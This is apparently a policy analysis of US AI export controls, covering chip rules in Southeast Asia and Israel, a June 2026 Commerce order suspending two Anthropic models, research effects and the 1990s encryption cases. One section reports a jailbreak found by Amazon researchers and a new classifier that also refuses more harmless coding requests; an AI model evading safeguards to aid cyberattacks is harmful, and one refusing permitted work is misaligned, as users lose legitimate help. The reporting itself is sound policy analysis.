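Israel also left the middle tier, but its chip designers cannot become "authorized", a temporary status for companies based in Taiwan or in countries that BIS counts as close partners. Foundries therefore need a license to deliver Israeli designers' advanced AI chips unless BIS has "approved" the designer. BIS lists approved designers by name (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). In April, BIS (2026) extended authorized status, so that designers that apply for approval by December 31, 2026 may count as authorized for another 180 days.

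Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that still lack approval. An established company can sell its existing products while it waits, but a start-up with a single chip may have nothing to deliver.

The rule also removes some of the ways foundries can rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a data center AI chip. This affects chip designers based in countries with existing license requirements and in the five new ones. A Singaporean company that designs an advanced chip for another market could face delays even though BIS does not want to control its product.

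### How governments and companies responded

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that Singapore could help US authorities inspect chips there, as it had at Megaspeed in June 2025. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that he thought Singapore could manage a loss of trade passing through it, but was more concerned about the chips that Singaporean companies use at home. The same day, Singapore's digital minister and the head of BIS agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access", according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. If these arrangements work, companies in Singapore might get licenses faster than companies in the other four countries.

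Malaysia said it would comply, but it lacked the information to do so. Johari told Parliament on December 1, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked the US government for a list of Nvidia's customers (*The Straits Times*, "Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs"). The country had approved 117 data center projects. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country but not for those that enter, and it did not require data centers to disclose their customers. The government now plans a disclosure law, and a wider data center bill should reach Parliament in 2027, but existing operators need their American licenses by mid-February.

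Fedasiuk expects the rule to put little burden on operators, because they should already know whom they serve and can collect basic information about customers. That is plausible for cloud companies that rent out their own chips, but less so for colocation companies, which provide buildings, power and cooling for other people's servers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says that colocation companies may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators.

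Some members of Malaysia's parliament worried that the country would be drawn into American policy. Its 2025 trade agreement with the United States has a clause on aligning with US export controls, and one member asked whether the agreement could force Malaysia to act against China, its largest trading partner. Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the rule's effect on the country.

### Forecasts of the cost

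CIMB, a Malaysian bank, judged that Malaysia had the most to lose in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, the restrictions would cut the country's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This scenario assumes that data center operations are disrupted for six months and that a quarter of current construction is postponed. The loss would be smaller if BIS issues licenses quickly. It could exceed the bank's worst case if Chinese tenants leave permanently, because the bank assumes the disruption is temporary.

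Other early figures are weaker evidence of the rule's effects. YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data centers use Nvidia chips, lost an eighth of its stock market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit (about $1.3 billion), in the week before BIS released the rule. Investors were reacting to YTL's possible dealings with Megaspeed and to the restrictions they expected. The Malaysian government cited 123.5 billion ringgit of approved data center and cloud investment as a sign of strength, but it had approved those projects between January and September.

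Malaysia's second finance minister also played down the risk, saying that Western companies dominate the country's largest data centers and use them mainly for themselves. This can be true even if half of the total capacity serves the Chinese market, as long as smaller operators serve most of those customers. In that case, the rule would hurt the smaller operators most, and they are also the least likely to qualify for the American exemption.

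The effects may appear first in financing. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders that licensing problems can delay projects, reduce revenue and lower the value of collateral. A bank that lends against AI chips in Malaysia expects to be able to sell them if the borrower defaults. Under the new rule, a sale inside Malaysia also needs a license unless the buyer has American headquarters, so fewer companies can bid. Lenders may therefore ask for higher interest or more security, which would raise costs even for operators with no Chinese customers.

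## The June 2026 order that cut off access to two AI models

The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule set chip quotas and included the first US export control on AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead restricted access to two models from Anthropic. The company switched both off for everyone for about 18 days. The loss of access is well documented, but there is much less evidence of the harm it caused, and most of that evidence comes from people who objected to the order.

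### Controlling a file and controlling a service

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the AI Diffusion Rule added a code to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. That many operations would take 10,000 H100s about 117 days, running nonstop at their rated speed.

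This control worked much like the controls on chips. It would have applied when a developer sent the file abroad or gave it to a foreign person, so BIS would have had one transfer to consider. After such a transfer, the developer cannot get the file back or see how the recipient uses it.

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send prompts over the internet to a server, which returns answers. The company that runs the server can check each request, refuse some of them and close an account at any time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on weights would therefore mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees, not ordinary users. A control on access affects every foreign customer.

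The AI Diffusion Rule did not cover access to models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June order appears to be the first in which the Commerce Department has treated a model itself, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

### From the letter of June 12 to the return of service

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests related to cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft,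 had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg published four days later. The letter required a license for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organization not incorporated there. The order therefore covered a British security company, a Canadian tourist in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not a French engineer with US permanent residency.

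The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It also threatened the company with criminal charges, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

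The department eased the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick, which removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the original order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Anthropic described the approved users, all US organizations, as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

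On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records the order as revoked, while S&P Global (2026) calls the change a partial reversal.

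Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. The company claims that the classifier blocks the reported method of getting around the safeguards in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

### Conflicting accounts of what set off the order

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two sides disagree about how serious the findings were and how Anthropic responded.

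David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

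Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. By June 30, after reviewing the Amazon report, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It said all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

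Some reporting supports Anthropic's view. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Another report suggested officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautions that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

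Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. However, Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong."

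If Anthropic has described CAISI's view correctly, it is hard to see how those safeguards justified the order. But the company is summarizing the findings of a government body it was negotiating with, and those tests may have taken place after June 12. The evidence suggests that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, though it is unclear what officials knew when they had only hours to decide.

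### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a security engineer in Warsaw asks Fable 5 to find flaws in some code, the model's weights stay on the server and only text travels to Poland. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the government is controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

If the government controls only the weights, Anthropic has exported nothing. If it controls certain outputs, whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the output contains. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, while a correction to an invoicing program would not. If the government controls access, any use of the model by the engineer requires a license.

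The June 12 letter fits the third possibility best because it named the two models but did not specify any kind of output. It also did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop or use.

Existing US rules make the access theory difficult to defend. The deemed export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also said that using software through the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the agency's website.

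In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreign remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks this authority now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because lawmakers sometimes pass bills to clarify powers an agency may already have.

The government can argue that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern, a case Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The department could also argue that extensive access can transfer much of a model's capability without transferring the weights. This can happen through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic itself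 has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, but the EAR exclude it from the deemed export rule. The distillation argument also seems to apply better to a customer sending millions of queries than to one engineer in Warsaw, and the license requirement did not distinguish between them.

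The department also relied on narrow legal grounds for an order that covered every foreign person. One was an EAR provision on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using this provision to impose a worldwide license requirement. The other was a section of ECRA that permits interim controls on emerging technologies. In a June 18 letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed that section's interagency and public notice requirements.

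Anthropic may also have been able to claim an exemption, because the EAR do not cover certain software that is already widely available to the public. The company negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, sued on June 23. The department withdrew the order a week later without settling whether remote use of a model is an export.

### What users lost

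The table separates what is on record from what someone has asserted.

| Users | Reported loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing members | Mythos 5 from June 12; some US organizations could return from June 26 | Company statements and the June 26 letter (Axios; Anthropic) |
| Legion, which has staff in Canada | Harm to its business that threatened its viability | The company's claims in its lawsuit (HSF Kramer; Rasser) |
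| Businesses using the models in their daily work | Work stopped partway through tasks | Described without a count of companies (Woodward and Rogoyski) |
| British researchers, companies and hospitals | An end to studies, tests and pilot projects | A statement by a member of Parliament that named no institution (Bracy) |
| Fable 5 users after July 1 | More refusals of harmless coding requests | Company statement, without a rate (Anthropic) |

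None of these sources estimates the financial losses or the number of security flaws that allied teams would have found in those 18 days. The largest number in the debate is Anthropic's reference to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." That is the number of people to whom the company had made Fable 5 available, and it is weak evidence of how many had come to depend on it.

The direct harm to most businesses was probably modest. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have built much around it, and its users could switch to Anthropic's other models. Legion may be an exception, but it had to show harm to win its case. The British claim about hospitals comes from Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, and is difficult to check without the hospitals' names.

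Security teams had more to lose, because Mythos 5 was meant to find flaws before attackers do. A bank or power company that patches a flaw three weeks late is exposed for those three weeks. But some Glasswing members may have kept an earlier version of Mythos that they had been using since April, because the order named only the two new models.

There is even less evidence about public bodies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access without warning, but they don't name any of them or describe what happened to their work. They also note that these users generally had no contractual remedy, a problem that would remain in a longer shutdown, when losses could be much larger.

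### A safety measure or a lever against allies

European politicians quickly described the order as a "kill switch." Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that "a nation that depends on others for its technology" could be unplugged overnight. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the order was probably a contested attempt to deal with a cybersecurity problem and was not aimed at Europe.

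Christakis's main evidence is that the administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, Americans included. He also argues that the law explains the focus on foreigners. Export controls offer no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American service at home. Emergency economic powers require a declared national emergency and a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to recalling a product. Officials who wanted the models offline that evening therefore had a ready legal tool only for cutting off foreign users.

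If Christakis is right, officials wanted American customers cut off too, even though the order did not cover them. He does not defend the way the administration acted. The order denied Mythos 5 to French and British teams protecting critical infrastructure but placed no restriction on American criminals. The United States also did not consult or warn its allies.

His argument fits the first two weeks better than the last few days. From June 26, approved American organizations could use Mythos 5 again, while allied ones had to wait. On June 30, Anthropic was still discussing access for its international Glasswing partners with the government. The June 26 exemption covered approved organizations' foreign employees, so the department had stopped treating nationality alone as the danger. It now decided which organizations to trust, and it trusted American ones first. This is consistent with a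 safety measure, but it left allied defenders with less access.

The security case for acting quickly is that some harms cannot be undone. Hoefer contrasts two tests for controlling a model. A government can restrict a model only if the model gives attackers something they cannot already get, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's defense relies on the first test. The case for the second is that a capability may spread before a government can prove it is new.

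That argument is stronger for weights, which nobody can recall, than for a service that the developer can monitor and switch off. But it partly applies to services too, because an attacker can keep the code a model has written. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, doubts that any technical fix can be permanent. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that controlling too much and controlling too little both fail, and that no choice is clearly better.

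Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They argued that it weakened defenders without hindering attackers much, because other models were already doing similar work every day and Chinese models with publicly available weights were only months behind. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, argues that the order damaged America's reputation as a reliable supplier, a concern that has led some customers to look elsewhere.

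Some critics suspected the order was retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in March after it sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The administration's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, because it suggests officials were worried about powerful models generally. But Anthropic received an order and a threat of prosecution rather than a request.

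### Later limits on advanced models

On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the US administration's request, it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners approved by the government. It planned a wider release in the following weeks. OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the limited release as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. The effect on foreign customers was similar, but because OpenAI limited its own release, they had no public rule to consult or license requirement to challenge.

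The standing review process comes from an executive order of June 2, ten days before the Anthropic letter. Under the order, developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and federal officials help identify "trusted partners" for early use. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. It gave agencies until August 1 to have the framework ready. Anthropic has since promised designated US government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

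According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee in July that BIS can restrict the models of developers that bypass this process, and that the industry now knows this. Developers can still decline a review, but doing so risks an export order. Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime, which fairly describes Anthropic's position from June 12 to June 30 but goes somewhat too far for GPT-5.6. Gizmodo cites a June report in The Information that officials were considering a broader system of control based on export law.

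Models could be controlled more predictably. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Foreign customers would then know in advance which models might become unavailable. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent review agency that could complete an emergency review in 72 hours, impose a temporary order and publish its conclusions within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might then require only a software fix and monitoring. Under his timetable, a temporary order could last longer than the June shutdown, but the government would have to justify it in writing and show that it was proportionate.

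Anthropic has also changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. In June it could not tell foreigners from Americans, so American businesses lost the models too, which gave both sides a strong reason to settle quickly. If the company could identify foreign users, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only them, and the government would face less domestic pressure to lift the order.

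## Effects on researchers

The June 2026 order cut off researchers along with every other customer, but export controls also create problems specific to research. They can limit which colleagues scientists may share technology with, how much computing power they can use, where they can publish and whether they may release their code. The publishing disputes and the encryption controls of the 1990s are well documented. Evidence on computing power is limited, and co-authorship data cannot separate the effects of export controls from those of other strains between the United States and China.

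### Foreign staff and students

Suppose a professor at a US university designs AI chips with a doctoral student from China who has no green card. They can develop and publish their own design without a license, because it is fundamental research. If a chip foundry lends them its process design kit, a set of confidential files on how its production line works, showing the student those files may require a license, because the research exemption does not cover them. Letting her run calculations on the university's H100s is not normally a deemed export, because she learns nothing about how to make an H100.

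The export-control exemption for fundamental research follows a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985. A company that funds university research may review a paper for its own trade secrets and patentable inventions, but the research loses the exemption if the company can veto its publication. Companies also keep much of their own research secret, so a foreign student whose university work is exempt could need a license for similar work after joining a chip company.

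US rules can also apply inside allied laboratories. If a Dutch institute shows controlled American technology to a Chinese researcher in Delft, US rules treat that as a deemed re-export. Allied governments' own rules are mostly narrower. The EU's dual-use regulation covers technology sent out of the EU, including by email, but it does not generally treat a conversation with a foreign colleague inside the EU as an export. Japan does control some transfers to foreigners within the country, and in 2022 it extended those controls to residents under strong foreign influence.

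The chip controls probably affected foreign staff less than they could have. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

The June 2026 order initially barred Anthropic's non-citizen employees from the company's two newest models (Fortune, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most of those companies' engineers out of their own models. This is probably an overstatement, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. For example, if a company had 1,000 engineers, 700 of them foreign-born, and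 400 of those 700 were citizens or permanent residents, the order would exclude 300.

It is unclear how much work the order stopped. Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks and Fable 5 after about 18 days. A longer order could have forced the company to reassign people or move them off its main projects.

Other employers could face the same problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may make a deemed export if its foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model, even indirectly. For example, a bank's internal software might automatically forward an Indian engineer's request in New York to a controlled model, even if no one at the bank decided to give her access.

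Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the number of foreign AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% decline in 2025 alone. That fall came before the June order, and visa policy and better opportunities elsewhere are more likely explanations than export controls.

### Computing power and research output

The kind of comparison that Bonnet and colleagues made for trade could also measure how the chip controls affected research. It would contrast fields that need many advanced chips with fields that need few, before and after October 2022, in China and elsewhere.

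Most of the available work does not measure how the controls affect researchers. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, analyze the gap in chip performance that the controls might create, but not its effect on research. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) examines how Chinese companies, mainly Tencent, coped with the controls. It infers from Tencent's published code which chips the company trained on, and argues that major Chinese companies still obtained controlled chips and got more out of the chips they could buy legally. Tencent has far more money and better suppliers than a university laboratory, so its experience is a poor guide to the effects on academic research.

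Some researchers have tried to use discarded hardware. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tests whether an Nvidia processor made for mining cryptocurrency can run AI models, partly to ease shortages that the paper attributes to the controls. This shows that some people felt a shortage, but it doesn't show how common shortages were.

Chinese research output remains high. According to cnyes' *AI研究格局巨變*, a Chinese-language news report, authors in mainland China accounted for 43.7% of the 5,356 papers at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and authors in the United States for 31.9%. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent together contributed 447 papers, although Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019. American institutions still led among papers chosen for oral presentation, with about 40% to China's 30%.

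These paper counts don't rule out harm. Chinese output might have grown faster without the controls, and many machine learning papers need little computing power. The counts also would not show whether researchers changed what they study, for example by working on efficiency when they could not train large models.

The controls may have made their own effects harder to study. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which tracks the world's largest AI computing clusters, covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing performance. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, after the United States had put several Chinese supercomputing centers on the Entity List. The chip controls may have given cluster owners another reason for secrecy, especially if they used smuggled chips.

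There is less evidence from third countries, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and only recently introduced license requirements for Brazil and four other countries. A university in São Paulo may now wait longer for its own server, but it can still rent chips from an American cloud company. Demand for AI chips has also exceeded supply almost everywhere, so export controls may not be the reason a university could not afford them in 2024.

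### Co-authorship before and after the controls

American and Chinese scientists have been writing a smaller share of their AI papers together, but the decline began before the chip controls. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that collaboration between the two countries on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China (2026). The share of machine learning papers with international coauthors fell from 2020 to 2024, which *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links to less collaboration between the two countries. That period includes the October 2022 controls, but also the pandemic.

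The share of China's papers written with foreign colleagues can fall while the number of joint papers rises. If Chinese scientists' output grew from 100,000 papers to 150,000 and the joint share fell from 25% to 20%, the number of joint papers would rise from 25,000 to 30,000. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) favors this kind of explanation. It finds that the international share of China's papers fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022, by 17.3 percentage points in psychology and only 2.7 points in engineering. If technology controls were the main cause, engineering should have been among the worst affected. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because fields that started with a small international share had less to lose.

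Broader data also suggest that collaboration with English-speaking researchers has declined for reasons other than chip controls. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examines 76,338 PLOS ONE papers, in all fields, whose authors were not native English speakers. By 2025 the odds that such a paper had an English-speaking co-author were 36% lower than in 2019. For example, if half the papers had such a co-author in 2019, about 39% would in 2025. Authors who can correct their English with AI tools may have less need for English-speaking colleagues.

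US allies' AI research ties with China had already diverged before 2022. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) measures whether countries work together more than their total output would predict. Between 2000 and 2021, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while Japan, Canada, Australia, France and others moved closer to both. Any comparison of British and Japanese collaboration with China after 2022 would need to account for that earlier divergence.

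Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should give a talk at a Chinese university. Another professor at an American university said he is very careful when dealing with counterparts in China, although his research is public. This looks like over-compliance, but visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a former US program against economic espionage, also shaped the climate in which both men work. However, *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, a Wired article, refers to an earlier analysis which found that American and Chinese researchers had largely continued to co-author papers at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference.

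### Conferences and platforms that excluded researchers

In March 2026 a dispute arose over which organizations could submit papers to NeurIPS, an AI conference. On March 23 its handbook for authors linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several sanctions lists, and appeared to bar papers from every organization on them. That would have excluded Huawei and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California and must obey US sanctions, but the law required it to exclude only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), people and organizations to whom Americans may not provide services. NeurIPS considers peer review such a service.

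Chinese organizations reacted within days. Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* reproduces statements from two of them. On March 25 the China Computer Federation urged scientists not to submit or review papers, and threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences unless the organizers corrected the policy. On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding travel to the conference and said it would not count NeurIPS papers in applications for its projects.

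NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said the restrictions applied only to Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), according to a Reuters report by Eduardo Baptista. That still excludes many organizations, since Yicai's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* puts the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873. The corrected text in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* also bars anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes is affiliated with an SDN.

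The correction did not undo all the damage. In April CAST was still refusing to count the papers, and a Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared for their careers. At least six scholars turned down senior reviewing roles. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review any papers, although the policy did not affect her or her university.

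Strictly speaking, this dispute was about sanctions. The Export Administration Regulations exempt papers submitted for publication to journals or open conferences, and the Entity List does not bar anyone from reviewing them. But a similar mistake followed Huawei's Entity List designation in May 2019. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large scientific publisher based in New York, told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. It lifted the restriction in early June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

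The US Treasury ruled that American journals needed permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, which affected IEEE's authors in Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. It reversed the ruling in 2004, The Transmitter reports.

Exclusions from software platforms can last more than a year. In July 2019 GitHub, the main website for sharing code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and other places under US sanctions. Users there could generally still reach public projects but lost access to private ones. Iranian developers regained full service in January 2021, after GitHub obtained a Treasury license. This took about 18 months because the law did restrict the service, so GitHub needed a license and not just a clarification of the rules.

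### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Until the late 1990s the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition. A scientist could publish a paper about an encryption method, but needed a license to put working source code on the internet, where foreigners could read it. In 1994 the State Department allowed exports of the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code, but not of a disk with the same code.

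As a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and in the early 1990s officials told him he needed an arms export license. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that he could freely publish his paper on the program but still required a license for the code.

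A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing system for encryption exports unlawfully restrained it before publication. When the government moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, she ruled against the new rules too. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel in San Francisco agreed by two votes to one. It objected that the rules set no clear standards or firm deadline for license decisions and did not let courts review refusals. The panel said it was not ruling that all software is speech.

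This decision is often cited as the one that established code as free speech, but it is no longer binding. The appeals court withdrew it that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the lower court, which later dismissed Bernstein's challenge to the new rules. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, in a case brought by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post programs for his course online. That court did not decide whether the controls were lawful.

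Litigation was only one reason for the change. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the failure of the controls to the spread of encryption through academic publication and open-source software, and to pressure from industry. American companies could not sell strong encryption abroad but foreign competitors could, and online shopping depended on it. Under the 2000 rules, anyone could post freely available encryption code online after telling the government where it was.

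US export controls on encryption in the 1990s harmed foreign users they were not aimed at. The international version of Netscape, then the leading web browser, had much weaker encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of its encrypted messages in eight days. Many websites kept supporting the weak "export" encryption long after the rules were relaxed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use it to intercept supposedly secure connections, including those of Americans.

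### How far the precedent applies to model weights

Like encryption code, published model weights are easy for anyone to copy and impossible to recall. US law currently treats the two in much the same way. The EAR do not cover published software and technology, and the AI Diffusion Rule applied only to the weights of closed models.

The precedent is a weaker guide to how a court would rule on model weights. Bernstein won because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. People cannot read a file of several hundred billion numbers that way, although scientists do study weights to learn how models work. A court could therefore accept a license requirement for weights that it would reject for a student's program.

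The 1990s dispute over exporting Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, Snuffle, is a limited guide to whether controls on AI model weights would work. A good programmer who read Bernstein's paper could write her own version of Snuffle. Nobody can rebuild a leading AI model from a paper without a great deal of data and computing power, so secrecy may delay foreign developers for much longer than it did with code, as long as nobody publishes the weights.

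In the 1990s a single student could create a controlled item, but few academics today could train a model above the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold. Many study or adapt models that companies release, so a control on open weights would affect academics mainly by stopping American companies from releasing new models.

The reasoning behind the June 2026 order could lead to such a control. McGuire told Schneider that if one took the incident at face value, he did not see how the government could permit an open model as capable as Mythos. American law would not stop a Chinese developer from releasing one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to let anyone download, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models,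 running without some of their usual safeguards, succeeded in six or seven.

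## Customers turning to other suppliers

Foreign customers can use a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, instead of American AI services. Customers who fear a cutoff may pay for an alternative even if the cutoff never comes, and that expense is a spillover when the customers are third parties. Chinese chip factories have been replacing American tools, and many governments are paying for AI systems under their own control. The rise of Chinese AI models is weak evidence that customers are switching because they fear a cutoff, since most of that rise came before June 2026 and low prices explain much of it.

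### When a backup is worth its cost

A customer who depends on one foreign supplier can weigh the yearly cost of a backup against the loss it would prevent. The backup is worth buying if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, L is the loss a cutoff would cause, r is the share of that loss the backup would prevent, and C is what the backup costs each year.

A hypothetical Danish bank relies on an American AI model to find flaws in its software. Losing the model suddenly would cost the bank $20 million. A tested backup would cost $500,000 a year and prevent 80% of that loss.

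| Bank's estimate of the yearly cutoff risk (p) | Expected loss prevented (p × L × r) | Cost of backup (C) | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $160,000 | $500,000 | No |
| About 3% | $500,000 | $500,000 | Break-even |
| 5% | $800,000 | $500,000 | Yes |

If the June 2026 order raised the bank's estimate of the risk of a cutoff from 1% to 5%, the bank would start paying $500,000 a year. Over ten years without another cutoff, it would spend $5 million. The bank got its model back when the Commerce Department withdrew the order, but it would keep paying until it believed the risk was below about 3%.

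The cost of switching, C, can also be negative. If the substitute meets the customer's needs and costs less than the American product, the customer saves money by switching even if it sees no risk in staying. In that case the export control did not cause the switch.

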